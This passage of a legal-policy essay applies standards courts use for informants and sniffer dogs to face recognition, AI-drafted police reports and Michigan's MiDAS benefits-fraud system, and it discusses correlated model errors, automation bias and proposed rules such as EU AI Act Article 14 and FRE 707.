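Courts rarely hear from people who were searched and found to have nothing, a problem that Justice Jackson described in *Brinegar* and that has shaped the law on sources ever since. In *McCray*, the majority quoted a New Jersey judge who wrote that a defendant who asks for suppression "seeks to avoid the truth". That was a fair description of a man carrying heroin, but someone whom the informant had wrongly accused would have had no heroin to suppress and no hearing at which to ask for the informant's name. In *Harris*, the justices knew that Aldo's second alert had led to nothing only because Harris was already facing charges over the first.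 If Aldo had alerted to other trucks with nothing illegal in them, their drivers would have had no reason to be in court.

Judges who rule on suppression also know what the search found. Douglas quoted an earlier decision's warning about "the familiar shortcomings of hindsight judgment". Applying for a warrant avoids hindsight because the judge decides before the search, but it doesn't address selection, since that judge may never learn the result.

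A wrong face match is somewhat more likely to be discovered than a sniffer dog's wrong alert, because the match can put an innocent person in jail. But if that person proves they were elsewhere, prosecutors normally drop the charges, and then no criminal court examines the software.

### What public defenders told researchers

Most criminal defendants in the United States can't afford a lawyer, so their chance of challenging software depends largely on public defenders, the lawyers the state provides. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in public defense, mostly public defenders, about face recognition, gunshot sensors and DNA software.

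Several lawyers said that police hid their use of face recognition. One described reports that went from having no suspect to naming one without explaining how, and another said the police would mention only an eyewitness. Some had missed software that the prosecution did disclose, because a laboratory report gave the program's result without naming the program and they didn't recognise the wording.

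When lawyers did know about the software, the records they wanted often didn't exist. One asked a company for its list of known bugs and learned that it didn't keep one. Another said that police had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight face recognition results, although the system returned about 200. The rest could matter a great deal to a defendant, since one of them might be the culprit. Wheetley's log was also incomplete, but software can easily save every result.

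The label "investigative lead" also made it harder for defendants to challenge the software. Defendants can ask for a hearing on whether evidence is reliable enough for a jury, but only if the prosecution plans to use it at trial. If the jury will hear only about the witness who picked the defendant's photograph, most judges won't hold a hearing on the software that selected the photograph for the witness to see. A rule that protects defendants from weak evidence at trial can therefore keep them from examining what led to their arrest.

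Most troublingly, lawyers said that when they came close to examining a tool properly, prosecutors or the company would withdraw the evidence, or prosecutors would offer a better plea deal. The lawyers usually accepted, because their duty is to their current client. The next defendant then faced the same software with no ruling to cite and no new information about its errors. Court records will therefore make a tool look better than it is, much as prosecutions do for a drug dog.

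Jin and Salehi didn't interview judges, prosecutors or companies, and their 17 interviews can't show how common these obstacles are. But the obstacles don't require bad faith. One national survey they cite found that almost 75% of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended caseload of 150 felonies or 400 lesser cases per lawyer per year, and a lawyer with that many clients can rarely spend a week on an algorithm.

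### Trade secrets and the search log

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence much of what these lawyers want. After an armed robbery in 2019, a state intelligence centre searched for a match to the robber's face and found none. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York police, whose software returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him from photographs. The trial judge refused to order the prosecution to disclose details of the search.

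The appeals court reversed that decision. Arteaga's lawyers had asked for details including the program's name and error rates, any edits to the picture, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The court reasoned that face recognition was new, and that nobody could tell whether these details would help Arteaga until the defence had seen them. This approach suits software better than *Franks* does, because it doesn't require a defendant to prove what a file contains before he can see it.

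The outcome was different for Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over $50 worth of crack cocaine. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint, Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the software gave his match a low score, but an analyst still told officers he was probably the culprit. Lynch said the match was wrong, but he never got enough information to test it.

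Companies often resist disclosure by claiming that their source code and methods are trade secrets. One interviewee told Jin and Salehi about a confidentiality agreement so strict that an expert who found a fault might have needed the company's permission to tell the court. The case for trade secrecy is much weaker than the case for the informer's privilege, though both are meant to keep a useful source available. An informant may be killed if his name gets out, while a company may lose business, a risk that a judge can reduce by ordering the defence expert not to share the code.

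The argument over source code also distracts from easier requests, such as asking the police why they chose the picture, how far down the list they looked and what other searches they ran. None of this information belongs to the company. The code of a program that learned from examples may reveal little about why it matched two faces, so letting the defence run the program on other pictures would be more useful.

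### A 93% match

*Dillon v. Jacksonville Beach* shows how much can depend on searches that nobody mentions. Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, sued over his arrest for trying to lure a child from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 his lawyers asked to add allegations based on evidence obtained through the lawsuit. The city opposed the request, and the court had not ruled by 2 December. The following account is from Dillon's side and has not been tested in court.

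In November 2023 a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a young girl to leave with him. A police sergeant used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. On 15 December a patrol officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, sent a search result that named Dillon and read "Similarity: 93%". Three days later an analyst in the same office reported running the picture through several face recognition programs "with negative results". Nobody compared the two findings or told the Jacksonville Beach police about the second.

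Scott O'Connell, the officer in charge, obtained a warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

Face recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers. The 93% score measures how close two of these sets are, not the chance that Dillon was the man in the footage. A judge who saw only "93%" would probably take it for near-certainty, so the judge needed to see the negative searches too. Those searches are good evidence against the match if the programs had Dillon's photograph to search, and no evidence either way if they didn't.

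Under *Franks*, however, the negative searches may not help Dillon much, because O'Connell says he never received them, and leaving out something you don't know is hardly deliberate or reckless. Dillon has a stronger argument about the plate-reader search that did not find his vehicles in the county. It is weaker evidence of innocence, since cameras don't cover every road, but O'Connell requested the search himself, knew the result and allegedly kept it from the judge. A sensible disclosure rule would cover every search that any agency ran for the case, whether or not the officer signing the affidavit knew about it.

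Dillon's lawyers also seem to have had trouble establishing which program picked him. The ACLU of Florida's *Complaint, Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), filed in June, identified it as FACES, a database of more than 38 million images run by another county's sheriff. The July version dropped that claim and no longer sued that sheriff. The tool in *Osorio* was undisclosed too. Unlike a person who pleads guilty to a minor charge, Dillon at least has civil rights lawyers and a lawsuit in which to demand documents.

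### When software writes the officer's report

In all these cases a person wrote the account that went to the judge, but that is changing. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes a police report from body camera audio, and Truleo sells a similar product.

The Arizona case of November 2026 began when a state trooper stopped a driver in Phoenix at about half past midnight on 29 October. According to the trooper's report, the car had been going 100 miles an hour, the driver's breath smelled of alcohol, and he showed six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. This would normally be ample evidence for probable cause. But Henderson reported that the document ended with a note that Truleo's AI had helped to generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's account.

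Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner acting as the judge, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written some or all of the allegations. He could not find probable cause and released the driver, but left prosecutors free to continue the case. A lawyer for the trooper's department responded that the trooper "remains the author" (ABC News, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, 2026). The department's policy requires troopers to check each draft against the body camera footage and correct any errors before a supervisor reviews it.

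Fenzel was right that he could learn very little from the note, since "assistance" could mean correcting the spelling or composing every sentence. But refusing to find probable cause was a drastic response to a question the trooper could have answered under oath in a few minutes. The refusal also gives officers a reason not to disclose that they used the software, since Fenzel would probably have found probable cause if the trooper hadn't mentioned it.

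Fenzel was more measured in a second case, from the town of Gilbert, in which an officer disclosed using Draft One. He rejected a charge of aggravated assault mainly because the report described no threat or movement towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence less weight because he didn't know how much the AI had contributed. Giving such evidence less weight fits the totality of the circumstances test better than rejecting it outright because AI was used.

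By then, county prosecutors had suggested a standard disclosure to police in an email that ABC15 obtained, according to Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026). They admitted that they didn't know exactly what judges wanted. Under the wording described in The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the officer would state that he used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for things like grammar and organisation. He would add that all the facts came from his own investigation, that AI did not establish any facts or determine probable cause, and that he takes full responsibility for the report.

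This may be accurate when an officer types his own account and uses software to tidy it. It is doubtful when a program writes the first draft from a recording, because the program then selects which events to include and how to describe them. A standard paragraph also has the same weakness as the stock descriptions of controlled buys in San Diego, which gave the judge no information about whether the particular buy in question had gone properly.

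### Whose account is it?

If a trooper remembers the driver swaying and the software only improves the wording, the trooper is still the source. He can swear to the statement, and a defence lawyer can cross-examine him about it. But if the software writes that the driver was swaying, and the trooper doesn't remember either way but leaves the sentence in because it sounds right, the source is the software's interpretation of a recording. Because the trooper has sworn to the sentence, the judge can't tell that it came from the software.

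Officers may rely on someone else's account, but since *Aguilar* they have had to tell the judge whose account it is and why they believe it. The detectives in *Franks* were accused of swearing to conversations that another officer had held. An officer who swears "I saw" about something he knows only from a draft makes the same kind of misstatement. But if he merely failed to notice an error, a court will probably call it negligence, for which *Franks* gives the defendant no remedy.

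In Heber City, Utah, Draft One wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a film was playing in the background, according to Nott's *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public*. That error is easy to notice, but a plausible one is more dangerous because a tired officer may accept it and later remember it as something he saw. Ferguson told Fortune (2024) that he feared the technology would make officers less careful with their writing. Gov1's *Can AI help police do their jobs?* reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police not to use AI for reports. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) warns that the tools may weaken officers' accountability and save them little time.

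AI-written reports have one advantage over informants' tips, because the camera recording survives and a defendant can compare the report with it. McCray had nothing to compare his informant's tip with. But the defendant also needs to know which words the software wrote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that only some police departments could list the reports they had produced with Draft One, and that a disclosure didn't show which parts the AI had written, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *Hillsborough sheriff deputies can now use controversial Axon AI for some reports*.

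Keeping the first draft would solve much of this. Suppose a report written from audio includes a claim that a driver smelled of alcohol. If nobody on the recording mentions the smell, either the officer added it from memory or the software made it up. A defence lawyer with the recording and the first draft could find out which in a few minutes.

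## Would these standards work for AI decisions outside policing?

A benefits office can stop someone's payments without a warrant or an affidavit, and the person who loses the money often has no lawyer. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide which claimants had committed fraud. No judge checked its findings in advance, so it is a good test of whether the questions courts ask about informants and dogs are useful outside policing.

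### What MiDAS knew

MiDAS checked people's claims against the wages their employers reported. According to the complaint described in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one formula spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over every week in it. Suppose a woman earned $2,600 in the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job. The formula would credit her with $200 for every week, including the five for which she truthfully reported no earnings.

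The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. As the same court explained in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), if she didn't reply within 10 days, or 14 if she dealt with the agency on paper, MiDAS recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers had the same result, even if she also said that she had not meant to give false information. The program had no way to distinguish lies from mistakes. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it only followed rules the agency had written. But a far more advanced system could make an accusation on equally weak evidence.

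Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, ten months after her benefits ended, and she did not answer it. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380, four times as much. Cahoo admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. Deleting them was careless, but it was not an admission of wrongdoing.

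Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to an old address. The computer log labels the decisions against her "batch", meaning automatic, and shows that they were made within seconds, late in the evening. She conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. She later signed a settlement in her bankruptcy case admitting fraud. Even people who can question a claimant may struggle to establish her intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing.

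### How often it was wrong

In late 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings the state had re-examined were wrong. That review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). A fuller review, which the State of Michigan (2017) announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, looked at every fraud allegation from the period. The allegations involved 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case. Where nobody had appealed, the results were:

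| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% figure is the better estimate for the computer, since it covers nearly twice as many cases as the 93%. The State of Michigan said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than fraud, but the agency punished people for fraud.

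The agency took tax refunds and part of the wages of people it accused. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt. Prosecutors had also brought criminal charges, which the state dropped against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those accused.

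### Which old requirement would have stopped it?

The two-part *Aguilar* test, which some states still use, would have been enough, because it requires an officer to tell the judge how an informant knows what he claims. The agency could have given a fair answer about the overpayments, because it had the employers' records. But if asked how it knew that someone had lied, in many cases it could have said only that she had not returned a form. Police can't treat silence that way, because the US Supreme Court said in *Florida v. Bostick* (1991) that refusing to cooperate with officers does not by itself justify detaining someone.

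Under *Gates*, other strengths can make up for a weak basis of knowledge, but MiDAS had no proven record of detecting lies, and payroll records don't corroborate an accusation of lying. Similarly, the building manager in Justice White's example could confirm everything except what was in the safe.

The standard for dogs would also have caught the problem if somebody had applied it before the system went live. A controlled test that included people who had made honest mistakes would have shown that MiDAS could not recognise them. A field record would have revealed the problem nearly as quickly. If the agency had checked 20 of the computer's findings at random in the first month, it would probably have found about 17 wrong.

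Relying on the accused to challenge the system, as *Harris* does with sniffer dogs, worked badly. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, while 62,784 fraud penalties went unappealed. Many claimants learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed.

### Rosa's claim

An invented case shows how the same questions apply to a more capable system. Rosa, a hotel cook, loses her job and claims benefits for six weeks, reporting no earnings. An AI system compares her claim with payroll records, finds that the hotel paid her $900 in the third week, and labels the claim "probable fraud".

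An official should first separate what is in the system's records from what the system has inferred. The payroll record is good evidence that the hotel paid Rosa. It doesn't show that she worked that week, because the money might be late wages. It also doesn't show whether she understood that she had to report it. If a language model adds that Rosa "concealed" the payment, it is attributing a motive to her without evidence.

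The next test is the system's track record. The agency pays 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are committing fraud, a base rate of 2%. The system flags 1,600 of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 2,940 of the other 98,000. The company that sells it can truthfully say that it classified almost 97% of claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. By the arithmetic used earlier for dogs and face matches, a flag is right 1,600 times out of 4,540, or about 35% of the time.

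That rate has to come from this task and this agency. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) warns that risk assessments may perform differently in another place or after local policies change, and recommends regular audits wherever they are used. It also objects to labels such as "high risk", because mock jurors greatly overestimated the probabilities behind them. "Probable fraud" has the same defect. An official who read "about one in three of these flags is fraud" on Rosa's file would know much better what to do.

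The agency could corroborate a flag by asking the hotel for its timesheets. Suppose timesheets show work during the claimed weeks for 90% of the people committing fraud and 10% of those wrongly flagged. That leaves 1,440 fraudulent claims and 294 wrongly flagged ones, so a flag with matching timesheets is right 83% of the time. The timesheets are better evidence than the manager's word. Employers in the United States often pay more tax when former workers draw benefits, so a manager may have a motive to contest the claim, just as a paid informant has a motive to accuse someone.

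The 10% is a generous assumption. In Michigan, most of the people wrongly accused of fraud had been overpaid, so timesheets might have confirmed the overpayment without showing intent to deceive. Before imposing a penalty, the agency would need evidence of intent, such as proof that Rosa had read a clear warning or had made a second false statement after someone pointed out the first.

### Asking for documents and stopping the money

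A 35% chance of fraud is a good reason to ask Rosa for her last payslip. She may lose an hour finding it, but it will probably show when she earned the $900. If the agency writes to everyone flagged, it will trouble 2,940 people who have done nothing dishonest and may catch 1,600 who have.

Stopping payments on the same evidence is much harder to defend. Suppose each person receives $350 a week and the agency takes six weeks to resolve each case. It would withhold about $6.2 million from people who had not committed fraud, to avoid paying about $3.4 million to people who had. If it kept paying, it might later recover some of the $3.4 million, but a family evicted for missing rent can't undo the eviction. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Terry*, where it let a detective pat a man down on evidence too weak for an arrest.

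The request for documents is a mild step only if the consequences of not answering are also mild. In Michigan, ignoring a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud and a fourfold penalty. If Rosa doesn't reply, the agency should try to reach her another way. It may eventually have to suspend her payments because it can't establish that she is eligible, but that wouldn't justify recording that she lied.

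### When the second checker is another model

The agency might prefer to have a second AI model read Rosa's file, which would be faster than writing to a hotel. Agreement between the two models is strong evidence only if they seldom make the same mistakes, and recent research suggests that language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were individually more accurate. Buying a better second model therefore doesn't solve the problem.

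*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were right were too often outnumbered.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the effect, since most of the mistakes can fall on one tempting wrong answer. But a decision about fraud has only two answers, so any two models that are both wrong about Rosa must agree. The important question for her is whether the models make mistakes on the same files.

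*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because part of the 0.77 must come from events that would have surprised anybody, and the human range comes from separate research. One of the models, GPT-4o, is also now old. Even so, the three models came from competing companies, and the high correlation suggests that models from different companies can't be assumed to make independent errors.

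The effect on Rosa's case can be large. An independent second model with the same error rates as the first would confirm 1,280 of the 1,600 correct flags and only about 88 of the 2,940 wrong ones. A second model that shares most of the first one's mistakes might instead confirm 95% of the correct flags and 80% of the wrong ones.

| Evidence against the claimant | Committing fraud | Not committing fraud | Chance of fraud |
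|---|---|---|---|
| First model's flag alone | 1,600 | 2,940 | 35% |
| Second model agrees, with independent errors | 1,280 | 88 | 94% |
| Second model agrees, with mostly shared errors | 1,520 | 2,352 | 39% |
| Timesheets show work in the claimed weeks | 1,440 | 294 | 83% |

An official who sees only that two systems agree can't tell whether the figure is 94% or 39%. The agency could find out by running both models on closed cases and counting how often the second repeats the first one's wrong flags. It would usually do better to give the second model new evidence. Even a copy of the first model can add information if it reads the timesheets, but a model that rereads the payroll file is mostly looking at the same $900 again.

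### When the second checker is a person

Requiring a person to approve each decision is the usual remedy, but it is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In Michigan, the review still reversed 44% of findings in cases that had gone to an investigator, though that was about half the rate for the computer alone. The investigators may have caught many mistakes, or the agency may have sent them cases in which fraud was easier to establish.

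One reason may be that staff could decide fraud cases by the same rules as the computer. An examiner who applies a rule that silence means fraud will reach the same conclusion as MiDAS, however carefully she reads the file. After August 2015 the agency stopped issuing automatic findings and said that trained staff investigated every case, contacting the claimant or employer if necessary. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* alleged that these reviewers used no more discretion than the software had.

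The design of the job can also discourage disagreement. CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. As *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* describes the plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, and the description mentions no such step for agreeing. This plan was still better than what the agency built, but a tired examiner with a long queue would have had a good reason to accept the system's answer.

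As with the Utah warrants, a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking. An agency can test this by adding flags it knows are wrong to the examiners' queue. If the examiners approve 90% of those and 99% of the correct ones, their approval raises the chance of fraud in Rosa's case only from 35% to 37%. That makes it even weaker evidence than the second model's agreement.

### Rules written for machines

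Michigan changed its law after the scandal. *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* prohibits penalties based on a "computer identified discrepancy" unless someone at the agency has examined evidence of an intentional violation. This is a good rule because it specifies what the person has to examine. An official who only confirmed that the payroll figures didn't match would not comply.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) notes that the Act treats law-enforcement systems as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list also covers AI that public authorities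 use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, so the people most likely to make an arrest may be exempt. Even where the rule applies, a second person who compares the same photographs relies on the same resemblance as the first. They would add more by checking where the suspect was that day.

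The two-person rule would not help Rosa, because it doesn't cover benefits. The Act might not have covered MiDAS at all, since its preamble says that the definition of AI should exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. That exclusion would seem odd to someone whose wages the state has seized. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

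In the United States, the main proposal for machines is a rule about what evidence a jury may hear. Proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output presented without an expert to the same reliability standard as an expert's opinion. Expert witnesses in federal court already have to use reliable methods, but it isn't clear that this requirement applies when there is no expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, gives the example of a face recognition result presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

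The committee published the rule for comment in August 2025. Many people thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought there was no problem yet to solve. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. It would require notice to the other side and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

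Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided to study it further rather than recommend it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

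*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a different proposal, by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee had thought the rule a poor fit for AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that the hearsay rules already contain a well-developed system for deciding which out-of-court statements to admit. He would treat AI more like an absent informant, whereas Rule 707 would treat it much like a dog whose handler must prove that it works.

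Neither rule would have protected the people MiDAS accused, because no jury heard the computer's findings before the agency took their money. Of these rules, only Michigan's requires evidence for the specific accusation before punishment.

### Are police standards too lax to copy?

A serious objection to borrowing from police law is that probable cause only allows officials to investigate. A search soon exposes a dog's mistake, and nobody goes to prison without a conviction. But cutting off someone's benefits because an AI system flagged them for fraud doesn't show whether they committed it. If they don't appeal, a decision based only on initial suspicion becomes final.

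MiDAS shows the danger of copying the probable cause threshold. If reviewers reversed 85% of the computer's findings, about 15% were right, which is above the 5% to 10% that Judge Boggs thought enough for probable cause. A court that considered only that rate might have approved a system that was wrong about most of the people it accused.

The objection is right about the threshold, but the questions still apply. MiDAS failed on basis of knowledge wherever the threshold is set. In American law, the constitutional guarantee of due process also already imposes stricter rules on taking benefits away. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before they stopped welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed them to stop disability benefits without a prior hearing, after weighing what the person stood to lose, the risk of error, the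 value of further safeguards and the cost to the government. A court could judge the risk of error much better from a hit rate and a test of the examiners than from an agency's assurance that a human is involved.

### Are they too slow?

The opposite objection is that nobody can investigate millions of automated decisions one by one. For decisions as serious as fraud penalties, there is usually less work than that suggests, because only the accusations need investigating. MiDAS decided 40,195 of the unappealed cases without human involvement in about 22 months. At two hours per case, roughly two dozen full-time examiners could have investigated them all. Their wages would almost certainly have been less than the $20 million settlement.

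The objection is much stronger for small, quickly reversible decisions. A bank that blocks a suspicious card payment can't write to the shop for records while the customer waits at the till, but it can text her, let the payment through if she confirms it, and count how often the block was wrong. The method for dogs fits better here than the method for informants, because a good test and a complete field record can justify acting quickly without corroboration.

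Small mistakes still add up, and the hit rate alone won't show how many people they affect. Bambauer's proposed limit on the extra fruitless searches that dogs cause would be easy to adapt. The bank could decide in advance how many honest customers it is willing to block each month, and raise the system's threshold once it has blocked that many. But before closing a customer's account for fraud, the bank has time to ask her for an explanation.
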